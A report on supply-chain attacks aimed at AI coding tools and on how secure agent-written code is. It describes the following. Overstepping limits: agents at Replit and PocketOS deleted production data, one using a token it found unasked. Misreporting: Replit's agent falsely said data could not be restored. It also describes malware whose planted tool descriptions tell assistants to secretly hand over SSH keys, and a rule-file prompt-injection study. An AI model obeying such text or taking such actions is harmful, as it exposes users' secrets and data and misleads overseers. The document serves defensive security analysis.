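*SANDWORM_MODE*, a February 2026 report by the security company Socket, describes 19 malicious packages on npm, the public registry from which JavaScript developers install code. The attackers relied on typosquatting, or giving a package almost the same name as a popular one. A developer who mistyped "supports-color" as "suport-color" got a package that worked as expected but also stole secrets. Three of the packages imitated Claude Code, with names such as "claud-code", and one imitated OpenClaw.

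The malware worked in two stages. As soon as a program loaded the package, the first stage searched settings files and environment variables for npm tokens and other secrets, and sent any cryptocurrency keys to the attackers. The second stage started immediately in a release pipeline, but on a laptop it waited 48 to 96 hours so that an automated test that watched the package for a day would miss it. It searched password managers and, like other self-spreading malware (known as worms), tried to add itself to packages and projects that the victim could change.

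The second stage also attacked AI assistants. It put an MCP server in a hidden folder under an ordinary-sounding name such as "dev-utils", then added the server to the settings of Claude Code, Claude Desktop, Cursor, Continue and Windsurf. The server offered three tools, supposedly for indexing a project, checking code and scanning dependencies. Each tool's description contained instructions for the assistant to first read the user's SSH keys, Amazon credentials and other secrets, then pass them to the tool without telling the user. The server saved whatever it received for the attackers to collect later.

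This route works only if an AI assistant follows the planted text, and Socket does not report how often assistants did. The rest of the malware read tokens and environment variables without an assistant, and Socket lists cloud and SSH credentials among the data it was built to upload. A victim without AI tools could therefore have lost many of the same keys.

The rogue server gave the attackers a second chance, because deleting the npm package would not remove the server or its entries in the assistants' settings. Socket therefore tells victims to check those settings for servers they don't recognise. The key files would also be opened by an assistant the developer uses every day, rather than by an unfamiliar program.

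Socket names no victims, and its researchers thought the attackers were still testing a "pre-release build". CrowdStrike's *Denying the Worm* (2026) describes a routine that destroys the user's files if the malware can neither spread nor send out data. The attackers had left that routine switched off in the version Socket examined.

### The TanStack worm

SANDWORM_MODE resembled Shai-Hulud, a worm that hit roughly 800 npm packages in September and November 2025, according to SecurityWeek's *New ‘Sandworm_Mode’ Supply Chain Attack Hits NPM*. A later campaign, Mini Shai-Hulud, caused confirmed damage at several companies. On 11 May 2026, its operators published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a set of open-source libraries for building websites.

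InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) summarises how attackers published malicious versions of 42 packages in six minutes. When outsiders proposed changes, TanStack's release pipeline ran some jobs with the project's own permissions. The attackers used this to poison a cache, a store of files that later jobs reuse. They then extracted a publishing token from a running job. The malicious versions therefore came from TanStack's real pipeline and carried valid provenance, a signed record of where a package was built.

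The malware ran on two OpenAI employees' devices. According to OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), the attackers reached some of the internal code repositories that the two employees could access and took a limited amount of credential material. The repositories also held the certificates that prove an application comes from OpenAI. The company found no sign of misuse, but it replaced the certificates and gave Mac users until 12 June to update their OpenAI applications, including the app and command-line program for its coding agent, Codex.

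Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, had a worse outcome. The malware ran on its build machines at 19:21 UTC, about a minute after the first malicious release. Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) says that the company replaced the credentials it believed the malware had exposed, but missed one. Three days later an attacker used that credential to copy all of the company's repositories, then demanded a ransom, which Grafana Labs refused to pay. The outside investigators it hired found no evidence of tampering in the code that reaches users.

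Neither company reports that an AI agent played any part, and the malware did not need one.

### From one developer's laptop to GitHub's repositories

The same worm also led to a theft from GitHub through Nx Console, an editor extension for managing large code projects. Nx's own account, *Postmortem* (Hsu, 2026), traces the theft to one contributor who was working on a project outside Nx.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
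|---|---|
| 11 May, 19:20–19:26 | Attackers publish the malicious TanStack packages |
| 11 May, 20:43 | The contributor installs one of them, and within a minute the attacker uses the stolen GitHub token |
| 12 May, 00:12 | A public advisory about TanStack appears |
| 16 May, 00:04 | Nx's logs record the last use of the token |
| 18 May, 12:30 | The attacker publishes Nx Console 18.95.0 under the contributor's name |
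| 18 May, 12:36 | A maintainer receives a routine email about a release that nobody had planned |
| 18 May, 12:47 | The maintainer withdraws the extension from Microsoft's marketplace |
| 18 May, 13:09 | Nx withdraws it from Open VSX, a second marketplace |

The malicious extension ran as soon as the editor activated it. It collected SSH keys, cloud credentials, GitHub and npm tokens, and the contents of any open session of the password manager 1Password. Security Boulevard (2026) adds that it targeted Claude Code's configuration.

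One of the affected devices belonged to a GitHub employee. GitHub's *Investigation update* (2026) says the attacker copied internal repositories, and that the attacker's claim of about 3,800 repositories was "directionally consistent" with the investigation. Some of the repositories contained excerpts from customers' support requests. GitHub also replaced the signing key for one of its products, so customers who run it had to install a new key before they could upgrade. GitHub does not name the extension, but the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Alert* (2026) identifies it as Nx Console 18.95.0. Nx's chief executive confirmed the link, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *GitHub Breach Traced to Malicious 'Nx Console' VS Code Extension*.

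No step in this case required an AI agent, though it often comes up in discussions of AI tools. According to Hsu, the contributor ran an ordinary install command, and Nx Console was an ordinary extension. Cursor could also run the malicious version because it is built on Visual Studio Code and accepts the same extensions. Claude Code's configuration was a target for theft, like the SSH keys next to it.

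Hsu lists four weaknesses and says that fixing any one of them would have broken the chain. The first was TanStack's, and the other three were gaps in existing precautions. The contributor's project had a waiting period for new packages, but it did not work. Nx's practice was to keep GitHub tokens in a password manager, but it did not check that contributors did so. Nx also required a second person to approve releases of its main products, but not releases of Nx Console.

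### Access granted to an AI service

At the hosting company Vercel, the weak point was Context.ai's AI Office Suite, which an employee had connected to a work account. The service let AI agents build documents and presentations and act in a user's other applications. Users allowed that access by giving the service an OAuth token, a credential that lets one service act in a user's account on another without the password.

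Trend Micro (2026) traces the breach to password-stealing malware that infected Context.ai in about February 2026. In March, Context.ai found an intruder in its Amazon cloud environment, hired investigators, informed one customer and shut the product down. Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026) says the company learned only on 19 April, partly from information Vercel provided, that the intruder had probably also taken users' OAuth tokens.

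At least one Vercel employee had signed up with a company account and granted "Allow All" permissions. Vercel (2026) says that the attacker took over the employee's Google Workspace account, used it to enter the employee's Vercel account, and from there reached internal systems. The attacker then read the environment variables of a limited group of customers. These variables could contain API keys and database passwords, and Vercel told customers to replace them. Vercel calls the variables "non-sensitive" because the customers had not ticked the option that prevents anyone from reading a value later. Vercel found no tampering with the packages it publishes, and closed the incident on 16 October.

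The companies emphasise different causes, though their accounts can both be true. Vercel stresses the compromise of Context.ai, which it says may have affected hundreds of users at many organisations. Context.ai says that Vercel was not a customer and that Vercel's settings apparently let an employee grant broad access. Neither company says whether Vercel had approved the employee's use of the product.

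AI contributed indirectly to the Vercel breach. An assistant that acts across a person's applications needs broad access to be useful, which gives employees a reason to click "Allow All". No model misbehaved, and no one has reported a planted instruction. A calendar or note-taking service with the same permissions could have exposed Vercel in the same way.

### Databases deleted without an attacker

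The agent's role is much clearer in accidents. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software community SaaStr, was running a 12-day experiment with Replit, an online service that builds software from descriptions. During the experiment, Replit's agent deleted data from a live production database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed this in a post that NDTV (2025) quotes, and called it "unacceptable". NDTV says that the agent deleted a "code base", but Masad's post refers to data.

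The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that the earlier state could not be restored. Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data manually. The confirmed harm was smaller than the first headlines suggested, although another user might have believed the agent and given up. Replit responded by automatically separating development databases from production ones, improving its recovery system and adding a mode in which the agent can only plan.

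PocketOS makes software for rental businesses. In April 2026, its founder, Jer Crane, reported that Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, had deleted the company's production database in nine seconds. The agent had run into a credential mismatch. According to The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”*, it tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. It used a token it had found, which PocketOS had not realised would permit the deletion.

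Railway's system accepted the request without asking for confirmation. The volume also held the backups, so one command deleted the volume and its backups. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* (2026) reports that Crane put more weight on these arrangements than on the model's decision. That reasonably explains why the damage was so large. The agent still found the token and chose the command without being asked to delete anything, though a tired engineer could have sent the same command. The Verge warns that some details come from the chatbot's explanation, which may be unreliable, and reports that PocketOS eventually recovered its data.

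A coding agent was essential to both incidents, and neither involved an attack on the agent. Replit's agent worked on Replit's own service, so that incident is a poor example of the risk to a laptop. The PocketOS incident is closer to how companies ordinarily use agents, which work with whatever credentials they can find.

OpenAI has also published cases in which its own agents misbehaved. These cases occurred at an AI laboratory and did not involve tools used by employees at an ordinary company, so they are weak evidence of how often commercial coding agents harm customers.

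### Which controls would have helped

Companies use several controls against these routes. An approved list limits employees to packages, extensions or services that someone has checked. Pinning fixes the version that a computer installs. A waiting period blocks new releases for a set time, in the hope that someone else finds any malware first. Separate backups are copies that nobody can delete with the credentials for the live data.

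The table sets each control against the cases and assumes that the control works as intended.

| Control | SANDWORM_MODE | TanStack packages | Nx Console | Vercel | Deleted databases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved list | Yes | Probably not | Probably not | Yes, if it covered outside services | No |
| Pinned versions | Not for a first install | Yes, until the next update | Yes, until the next update | No | No |
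| One-day waiting period | Unclear | Yes | Yes, if it covered extensions | No | No |
| Separate backups | No | No | No | No | Would limit the loss |

**Approved lists** work best against impostors. Nobody would knowingly approve "suport-color", and a list would also block a package whose name a model had invented. Lists are much weaker when attackers take over something people already trust. Infosecurity Magazine notes that Nx Console had 2.2 million installs and a verified-publisher badge, so a company that used Nx would probably have approved it. *GitHub Breach 2026* (2026), by the security consultancy ProCheckUp, recommends an approved list of extensions that also blocks newly published ones where possible. To stop the Nx Console attack, the block would also have to cover new versions of approved extensions.

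For Vercel, the relevant list would have covered the outside applications that employees are allowed to connect to their Google accounts. Such a list is easy to overlook because a security team that controls every program on company laptops may still let employees give a website access to their email.

**Pinning** usually relies on a lock file, which records the exact version of every package in a project. Installing from the file gives the recorded versions, even if a malicious version came out an hour earlier. Hsu does not explain why the contributor's install picked up a new TanStack version, but a strictly enforced lock file from the day before would have prevented it. The equivalent for an extension is turning off automatic updates. Nx advised everyone who had automatic updates on while the malicious version was available to assume their machine was compromised.

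Pinning only postpones the decision about when to update. It also depends on the installer checking what it receives, which the coding agents affected by Plugin4Shell did not do.

**Waiting periods** were, at least in theory, the best defence against the May attacks. Hsu argues that waiting was the only defence available to people installing the malicious TanStack versions, because those versions had valid provenance. That claim is too strong for people who already had a lock file. OpenAI was also introducing software to check the provenance of new packages, but such a check would have passed the malicious versions.

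A one-day wait would have avoided both the malicious TanStack releases and the Nx extension. The public advisory about TanStack came less than five hours after the last malicious release, and both marketplaces removed the Nx extension within 40 minutes. Hsu says that any waiting period would have stopped the contributor's install, but the package was already 77 minutes old, so a one-hour wait would not have stopped it.

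Both organisations that describe such a control had trouble implementing it. The contributor's project specified a seven-day wait, but it also specified version 10.14 of pnpm, the program that installs its packages. pnpm has supported the setting only since version 10.16, and the older version ignored it without a warning. OpenAI was still rolling out its waiting period, and the two affected devices had not yet received it. Hsu recommends an automatic check that the installed pnpm is recent enough. A company could also test the control by trying to install a harmless package released that morning and confirming that the installation fails.

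The setting belongs to the package manager, so it applies to installs by coding agents as well as by people. But an agent that can edit the project's settings could remove it, so it is safer to enforce the rule somewhere the agent cannot edit, such as a company-run copy of the registry.

Waiting also delays security fixes, so a company that holds back every release for a week needs a quick way to make exceptions. The method also relies on someone examining new releases during the wait. Scanners can do some of this without installing anything, but they have more trouble recognising malware that hides its purpose until it runs. SANDWORM_MODE's own delay starts when a package arrives on a machine, so time on the registry does not count towards it. Socket does not say how long the packages were available, so it is unclear whether a one-day wait would have helped.

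**Separate backups** would have given PocketOS an intact copy to restore after the agent deleted its live database, though they would not have prevented the deletion. The backups need separate permissions as well as a separate location, because a copy in another city is no help if the same token can delete it. Replit's division between development and production can prevent the deletion itself, since an agent that works only on a test database cannot delete the live one. A company like PocketOS could get the same protection by giving the agent its own credential without the right to delete storage. These measures protect against deletion and don't help against theft like that at Grafana Labs and GitHub, where attackers copied repositories that the companies still had afterward.

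### How common such incidents are

These cases cannot show how often incidents happen, because nobody knows how many companies used coding agents in the same months without trouble, or had trouble and did not disclose it. A company may have to tell customers about stolen data, but it has little reason to announce that an agent deleted a folder on one employee's laptop. The PocketOS incident became well known because the company's founder described the deletion publicly.

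Several of the victims discovered their incidents almost by chance. The attacker had used the stolen token in Nx's repositories for several days before a maintainer happened to read a routine email. Hsu acknowledges that no system Nx had built detected the attack. Grafana Labs learned of the copying only after the ransom demand, and a thief who had sold the code quietly might have gone unnoticed for much longer. Context.ai knew about its intruder for a month before it recognised that the tokens had been taken. CrowdStrike points out that the SANDWORM_MODE malware may wait longer before acting than some companies keep their records, in which case an investigator could see the theft but not the installation that led to it.

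Hsu's account of the malicious Nx Console version is thorough but leaves the number of victims uncertain. Microsoft's marketplace recorded 28 installs and Open VSX recorded 41 downloads, while Nx's data showed about 6,000 activations. One user can activate an extension many times, and the marketplace's count may leave out automatic updates. Nx and Microsoft had not reconciled the figures when Hsu published the account.

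Catalogues of AI incidents have the same problems and can add errors. Software wrote the OECD incident monitor's entry on PocketOS, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). The entry reports a 30-hour outage and significant data loss, but The Verge reports that the company recovered the data. Counting such entries would mostly measure press coverage.

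The reports are also an unreliable measure of how often agents are involved. Investigators who don't check the agent's transcript may attribute its actions to the developer. But incidents known to involve agents are more likely to be reported, since a deleted database attracts more attention when an AI deleted it. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

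## How secure the code is that agents write

Researchers study how often coding agents write insecure code by giving them test tasks with hidden security checks, scanning the changes that developers commit, or auditing finished applications already online. The results range from less than one scanner warning per 1,000 lines of code to at least one flaw in 91% of applications, largely because the studies count different things.

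### Test tasks built from real flaws

The *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026), published in October, uses 150 security flaws from real projects. Of these, 115 have public CVE numbers, and security experts built the other 35 from flaws in Java code at their own companies. The team turned each flaw into three tasks by removing different amounts of code. At function scale, they removed only the functions that had contained the flaw, a median of 94 lines. At file scale, they removed whole files, and at repository scale, they removed a large part of the project, a median of 2,480 lines. The agent must write the missing code from a description of what that code must do. The description never mentions security, just as a vibe coder might ask only for features.

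When the agent stops, a separate program rebuilds the project and runs two hidden sets of tests. The functional tests check that the software matches its description. The security tests try to exploit the original flaw in the running program. A solution has to pass both sets, because a program that does nothing would pass the security tests.

Five of the six agents passed the functional tests on roughly 90% of the 450 tasks, but the share of solutions that were both functional and secure was far lower, at 25.1% for Claude Fable 5, which did best, and between 16.4% and 24.7% for the others. The best agent avoided the same flaw at all three scales in only about 12% of the scenarios.

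In one task, the agent had to write a service that imports archives of files in YAML, a common text format for settings. Kimi K3 wrote 207 lines and 33 checks of its own, fixed a bug with corrupt archives, and passed all 14 functional tests. But it read the files with the YAML library's default loader, which can create whatever kinds of objects an uploaded file specifies. The code failed all four security tests. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used the library's safe loader and passed.

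The agents did best on memory safety, where 34.3% of solutions passed both sets of tests. The defence is often a check on the size of some data, which careful programmers include anyway. They did worst on flaws that reveal information to the wrong person, where 0.7% of solutions passed both. Wu and colleagues point out that avoiding these flaws requires a decision the description never states, such as which data a response may contain.

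Larger tasks did not produce less secure code. GPT-5.6 Sol's best result was at repository scale, where nearly a third of its solutions were secure. Wu and colleagues suggest that an agent filling a gap in existing code tends to follow the surrounding structure and recreate the flaw, while an agent designing a whole module can choose its own checks.

These results don't mean that three quarters of agent-written code is insecure, because every task covers a place where the original developers made a security mistake. The team also favoured flaws with long, complicated fixes. Ordinary code has fewer places where such mistakes are easy to make. The original developers would have scored zero on the same tasks, and the benchmark has no scores from other human programmers for comparison. Some agents also reproduced the original project's code from memory, including the flaw. This should happen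 less often with new software.

### Where the 45% figure comes from

The widely quoted claim that 45% of AI-generated code fails security tests dates from mid-2025 and comes from Veracode, which sells code-scanning software. Its *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) describes the method and reports the same figure for newer models. Each model completes 80 functions, five for each combination of four programming languages and four types of flaw. Each function can be written securely or insecurely, and Veracode's own scanner checks the result.

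Results varied widely by type of flaw. In the spring test, 82% of solutions avoided SQL injection, in which a visitor's input changes a database query, and 86% avoided weak encryption. Only 15% avoided cross-site scripting, in which one visitor's input runs as a program in another visitor's browser, and 13% avoided log injection, which lets an attacker forge log entries. Veracode's overall failure rate would have been about 16% if it had tested only the first two types, and 86% if it had tested only the last two.

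Progress has been slow on the hardest types of vulnerability. The failure rate for cross-site scripting was 86% in the original test, according to Security Today's *AI-Generated Code Poses Major Security Risks* (2025), and 85% in spring 2026. In July 2026, Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026) put the overall failure rate at 44%. The best model, GPT-5.5, passed 68% of the tasks. *AI-generated code is still frequently failing security checks* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that Claude and GPT-6 models topped the ranking by the end of October.

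Veracode tests models without a harness, so the models cannot run the code or look at the rest of a project. Veracode's figures therefore describe a model's first draft of a short function better than they describe the work of a coding agent.

### Commits by real users

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) examines code that developers chose to keep. The team first released its dataset in April 2026, and the September version contains almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 public repositories. The developers had installed Entire, a tool that logs their sessions with coding agents and records which committed lines the agent wrote.

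The team ran Semgrep, a scanner that looks for risky patterns in source code, on the project before and after each commit. They counted the new warnings in files the commit had changed. Vibe-coded commits added 0.47 warnings per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.12 for commits in which people wrote all the code. The table applies these rates to 10,000 added lines.

| Who wrote the committed code | Findings added | Findings removed | Net increase |
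|---|---|---|---|
| People only | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| People and agents | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Agents, at least 99% ("vibe coding") | 4.7 | 0.8 | 3.9 |

A team that vibe-coded 10,000 lines would expect about 3.5 more new findings than a team that wrote the same amount by hand. Code that people and agents wrote together had almost the same net increase as human-only code, so using an agent does not by itself explain the higher rate. The study defines vibe coding by who wrote the lines, so some of the developers it counts as vibe coding may have read every line before committing it.

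A finding is a warning about a pattern in the code, and an attacker may have no way to exploit it. For example, one of Semgrep's rules warns when a program builds a shell command from variable text. A website visitor who can supply that text may be able to run commands on the server, but there is no danger if the text can only be one of three names written into the program. A third of the findings came from one rule about GitHub workflow files, which warns when a release pipeline identifies an outside tool by a version label that the tool's owner can move. This is the pinning problem from earlier sections, and it does harm only if someone tampers with the tool.

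Semgrep also misses some flaws, especially a lack of access checks, because a scanner has no information about which customers should see which records. There could therefore be fewer or more exploitable flaws than findings.

The groups may also differ in ways unrelated to who wrote the code. Developers who let an agent write everything may have less experience, or they may be starting new web applications while other developers maintain mature libraries. New projects need new workflow files, which can trigger the most common warning. Comparing commits within each project would help, but *SWE-chat* has little data for many projects. *Between the Commits* (2026) found a median of eight logged sessions per repository in the 205 repositories it examined.

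Very large commits may also have skewed the comparison. The overall rate was 0.13 findings per 1,000 lines, barely above the human-only rate. If that figure was calculated across all added lines, vibe-coded commits supplied at most about 6% of them, although vibe coding made up 41% of sessions. Some human-only commits must then have been very large. Copied libraries or generated files in a few of them could have lowered the human-only rate even if the code developers wrote themselves was no safer.

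*Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites a study by Schreiber and Tippe of 7,703 files with signs of AI authorship, 12.1% of which had at least one detectable weakness. The rates were highest for Python. This share of files is not directly comparable with a rate per line or with Veracode's share of tasks.

### Flaws in published applications

*Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026) audited live web applications. It started with GitHub projects that contained traces of Claude Code or Lovable, a service that builds applications from descriptions, and narrowed them down in several steps.

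| Selection step | Projects left |
|---|---|
| Traces of Claude Code or Lovable | 74,800 |
| Documented applications or tools of a suitable size | 38,078 |
| First commit by AI, and at least 90% of commits and lines by AI | 9,041 |
| Web applications | 8,695 |
| Live on the internet | 984 |
| Random sample for the audit | 200 |

Two coding agents, each with two sets of security instructions, audited every application. After removing duplicates, the researchers had 2,125 possible flaws. Another agent then looked for a way to exploit each one and tried harmless probes on the live sites, which left 1,287. Two of the researchers reviewed these independently and accepted 1,186. This is much stronger evidence than a count of scanner warnings, because people checked that an attacker could use each flaw.

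The audit found at least one flaw in 182 applications (91.0%). The affected applications had a median of six flaws. The researchers rated 65.77% of the flaws critical or high. Broken access control was the most common category, with 339 flaws across 64% of the applications.

The audit has no comparison group of human-written applications. Half of the 9,041 projects went from first to last commit in about eight days or less, and small websites built that quickly might have many flaws whoever wrote them. All the projects were public, so a company's internal tools could be more or less secure. The similarity between the audit's 0.41 flaws per 1,000 lines and the 0.47 in *SWE-chat* is a coincidence, because the audit counted confirmed flaws in finished applications, while *SWE-chat* counted automatic warnings in new code.

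### Eight ways the flaws arose

Deng and colleagues read the code, comments and commit history behind every flaw and sorted the causes into eight failure modes, which they grouped into three classes. In memory defects, the agent loses track of a security requirement. In objective defects, getting something to work takes priority. In knowledge defects, the agent or the user doesn't recognise the requirement.

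| Class | Failure mode | Flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | A protection reaches only part of the code | 110 |
| Memory | Temporary code goes live unfinished | 50 |
| Objective | The design suits a demonstration, not real use | 174 |
| Objective | A repair removes a security control to clear an error | 100 |
| Knowledge | The code breaks a security rule nobody stated | 658 |
| Knowledge | The agent leaves a necessary step to the user | 72 |
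| Knowledge | The code relies on an invented technical detail | 13 |
| Knowledge | The instructions themselves are insecure | 9 |

In one application, the sign-in code looked up the email address a visitor entered and logged the visitor in. The code included a comment to add a password check once the database had a password field. The application went live without the check, so anyone who knew a user's email address could log in to that user's account.

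The researchers rarely had the users' original prompts, so they partly inferred the causes. They could identify an insecure instruction only if it remained in the project's files or comments. Some of the 658 flaws they blamed on unstated rules may have resulted from what the user asked for.

### From a prompt to exposed data

Suppose a shop owner asks Lovable for a website where customers can sign in and see their orders. The agent creates a database table for the orders and a page that displays them. On many such websites, the visitor's browser requests data directly from the database, so the database needs rules that limit which rows each visitor can read. Programmers call these rules row-level security.

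Suppose an agent builds a web page that requests only the signed-in customer's orders. If the agent has not added a suitable rule to the database, only the page restricts which orders are requested. A stranger can bypass the page and get every customer's orders by sending a broader request directly to the database. The site's owner could test the page, see the right orders and publish the site without discovering the problem, because the page never makes that broader request.

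Deng and colleagues cite a case of this problem on real Lovable sites, CVE-2025-48757, rated 9.3 out of 10 for severity, in which inadequate row-level security let people read any user's data without signing in. In their own sample, broken access control on a live healthcare platform exposed a large volume of customer information. The shop's fix is a database rule that compares each row's owner with the person making the request, along with a test that signs in as one customer and requests another's orders.

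### Package names that a model invents

A model can also write code that depends on a package that doesn't exist, because it produces names that fit the patterns in its training data. If many libraries have a companion package ending in "-client", for example, the model may add "-client" to the name of a library that has no companion. Normally the installation fails and the agent tries something else.

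An attacker can exploit this by asking popular models for help with many programming tasks and noting which nonexistent package names recur. The attacker then registers one of those names on a public registry, such as npm for JavaScript or PyPI for Python, and uploads a malicious package. When a model next suggests that name and the developer or agent installs the package, the attacker's code runs with the developer's access. Checking that the package exists doesn't prevent this, because the attacker has already created it. The package controls described in the section on incidents, especially a list of approved packages, work better.

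An attacker can plant instructions that steer an agent to a malicious package, without waiting for the model to make a mistake. In *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) put such instructions in rule files to try to make agents replace a popular Python package with the attacker's. Their October study used a private copy of the registry, and the "malicious" packages only printed a message. The title is a little misleading, since the attacker supplies the package name and the model doesn't hallucinate it.

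On average, agents imported the planted package in 79.29% of the tasks where they would otherwise have correctly used the real one. The average was 67.68% on a stricter measure, which required the finished code to run and trigger the planted package. An automated search had refined the instructions over many trials. A handwritten attack from earlier research averaged 14.99% and 11.35% on the same measures.

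The main experiment favoured the attacker because Wang and colleagues switched off all manual confirmations and refined the instructions on the same harness and model that they then attacked. They also used five openly available models in one open-source harness, so the averages do not describe Claude Code or Codex with their usual models. On the stricter measure, the success rate averaged about 28% across packages for the small Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and 87% for Gemma 4 31B. The team reports that the attacks also transferred to other harnesses and models.

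Existing prompt injection detectors either missed most of the poisoned rule files or raised many false alarms. The package name is easier to check than the rule file because it has to appear in the code. In this experiment, every planted name was the real package's name with a short ending added, and a reviewer or a list of approved packages could have caught it before installation.

### How much prompts and harnesses help

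Wu and colleagues repeated their benchmark on four models with one extra sentence that asked for secure code. The table shows the share of solutions that were both functional and secure.

| Model | No reminder | With reminder |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.7% | 46.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | 21.3% | 38.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 22.0% | 37.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 18.0% | 19.1% |

With the reminder, three of the models wrote safer code, and the share of solutions that worked barely changed. These models could evidently apply some defences that they had not used before. But most solutions still failed, and flaws that reveal information remained almost as common as before.

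Deng and colleagues tested a wider range of changes. They took 70 flaws from their sample, restored each project to its state before the flaw appeared, and asked an agent to write the same feature again. They ran each of eight set-ups three times per flaw, for 210 runs per set-up.

| Set-up | Runs in which the flaw returned |
|---|---|
| Short prompt with GPT-5.6 Terra (baseline) | 25.7% |
| Prompt asks for code ready for production | 11.0% |
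| Harness has a security skill | 11.9% |
| Prompt asks for well-structured code | 22.9% |
| Prompt asks the agent to review its changes | 23.8% |
| Stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol | 26.2% |
| Weaker model, GPT-5.6 Luna | 39.5% |
| Prompt gives detailed technical instructions | 45.7% |

Asking for production-ready code and adding a security skill each cut the rate by more than half. Asking the agent in general terms to review its own code made little difference. Detailed technical instructions made the code much less secure, apparently because the agent followed them literally and used less of its own judgement. A non-expert who copies technical specifications from elsewhere could therefore get less secure code than one who only describes the goal.

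The low baseline does not prove that newer models have learned to avoid these flaws. All 70 flaws had already occurred once, but an agent's choices vary by chance, so many would probably not have recurred even with the original model. In 22% of the combinations of flaw and set-up, the three identical runs did not all give the same result. The researchers also checked only for the original flaw or a similar one, so a run that avoided those could still have introduced others.

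In 90 of the 434 runs where the flaw returned, the agent mentioned the risk but still delivered the insecure code, often with a warning or a comment. Deng and colleagues recommend that the harness prevent a task from being marked as finished until the agent has resolved any risk it has mentioned.

### Published vulnerabilities traced to AI tools

Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* looks for CVE entries whose flaw came from AI-generated code. By 24 March 2026 it had found 78, of which 43 were critical or high in severity. InfoSecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* reports six such entries in January, 15 in February and at least 35 in March.

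The project had scanned 46,831 security advisories, but its 78 cases can't be used to calculate AI's share of vulnerabilities, because the researchers can count a case only if the code's history contains evidence of an AI tool. Developers often remove such traces or never create them. *LLMVul* (2026) found a mark of AI authorship on only 2.2% of 321,000 commits. Hanqing Zhao, one of the Georgia Tech researchers, told The Register (*Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*) that the count is a lower bound and the true number is probably five to ten times higher. OpenClaw, for example, has more than 300 advisories and appears to be heavily vibe-coded, but the team could confirm AI involvement in only about 20.

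The rise from January to March could mean that AI code became more flawed, that there was more of it, or that more developers left the tools' marks in place. The count also includes no comparison with human-written code, so it cannot show whether AI-written code has more vulnerabilities.

### Agents that review and repair code

Agents also repair published flaws. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) found direct evidence of AI involvement in the fixes for 448 security advisories across 183 repositories, nearly all from 2026. That is far more than Georgia Tech's 78, but the difference does not show that agents repair more flaws than they create. The repair study covers six more months, and fixes are usually newer than the flaws they remove, so they are more likely to date from a time when developers used agents and labelled their work. A label also does not show how much of a fix the agent wrote,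 or whether the fix introduced another problem.

Review before release could prevent some flaws. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) describes a test built from real flaws in software projects. For each flaw, the test pairs the change that introduced it with a second version of that change in which the flaw is repaired. A reviewer that understands the problem should object to the first version and not raise the same objection to the second. A reviewer that objects to everything would fail this comparison, though it would appear to catch every flaw if it saw only the vulnerable versions.

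The audit of published applications gives some idea of how well dedicated reviewers can find flaws. The agents found 95.70% of the known flaws in an application called Juice Shop. This may be an easy test because the models' training data probably describes many of those flaws, although some became public later. Two outside researchers also examined 20 of the published applications without seeing the agents' reports, and found nothing that the agents had missed.

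These reviewers also raised many false alarms, and only 56% of the 2,125 possible flaws remained after the later checks. Auditing the 200 applications took about 128 hours of computing time. Each application took about 39 minutes and 14 million tokens. A company could run such an audit before a major release, but someone would still have to sort the real flaws from the false alarms.

Using a different model as the reviewer may help, because models make different mistakes. In the *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, at least one of the six agents produced a working, secure solution for 44.0% of the tasks, compared with 25.1% for the best single agent. But a company would reach 44.0% only if it could always tell which of the six solutions were secure.

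### How to measure the net effect

A fair test would randomly assign similar features at the same company to developers with and without agents. After the company's usual review, testers who did not know how each feature was written would look for exploitable flaws. They should count flaws per finished feature rather than per line, because an agent that used twice as many lines for the same feature and introduced the same number of flaws would have half as many flaws per line.

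The test would also have to count the older flaws that each group repaired, and consider how serious the flaws were and how long they stayed live. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) tracks whether later changes remove problems introduced by AI-written commits in more than 6,000 repositories, which could provide some of this information. The amount of software also matters, because if developers with agents finish twice as many features, with the usual number of flaws in each, the company has twice as many flaws to find.

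Agents would improve security overall if the group using them ended up with fewer serious flaws than the group without them, counting both new flaws and repairs. They could help experienced teams with strong review and harm people who publish whatever the agent produces, so a study should report results separately for each group. For someone who cannot program, the right comparison may be a commercial product or a spreadsheet, since that person would not have written the application by hand.

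Smaller studies could settle some of the doubts sooner. Researchers could repeat the audit of 200 applications on human-written websites of similar size and age. They could also compare vibe-coded and hand-written commits by the same developer in the same repository if *SWE-chat* had more sessions per project. If the vibe-coded commits still had about four times as many findings per line, differences in skill between developers could not explain the gap.

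## What endpoint security software can see

Planted instructions, malicious packages and agents' own mistakes usually do their damage on the laptop, where many companies already run endpoint detection and response (EDR) software. Security vendors disagree about how much agent activity EDR can detect, and several now sell an additional kind of product for agents.

### The dispute over a new product category

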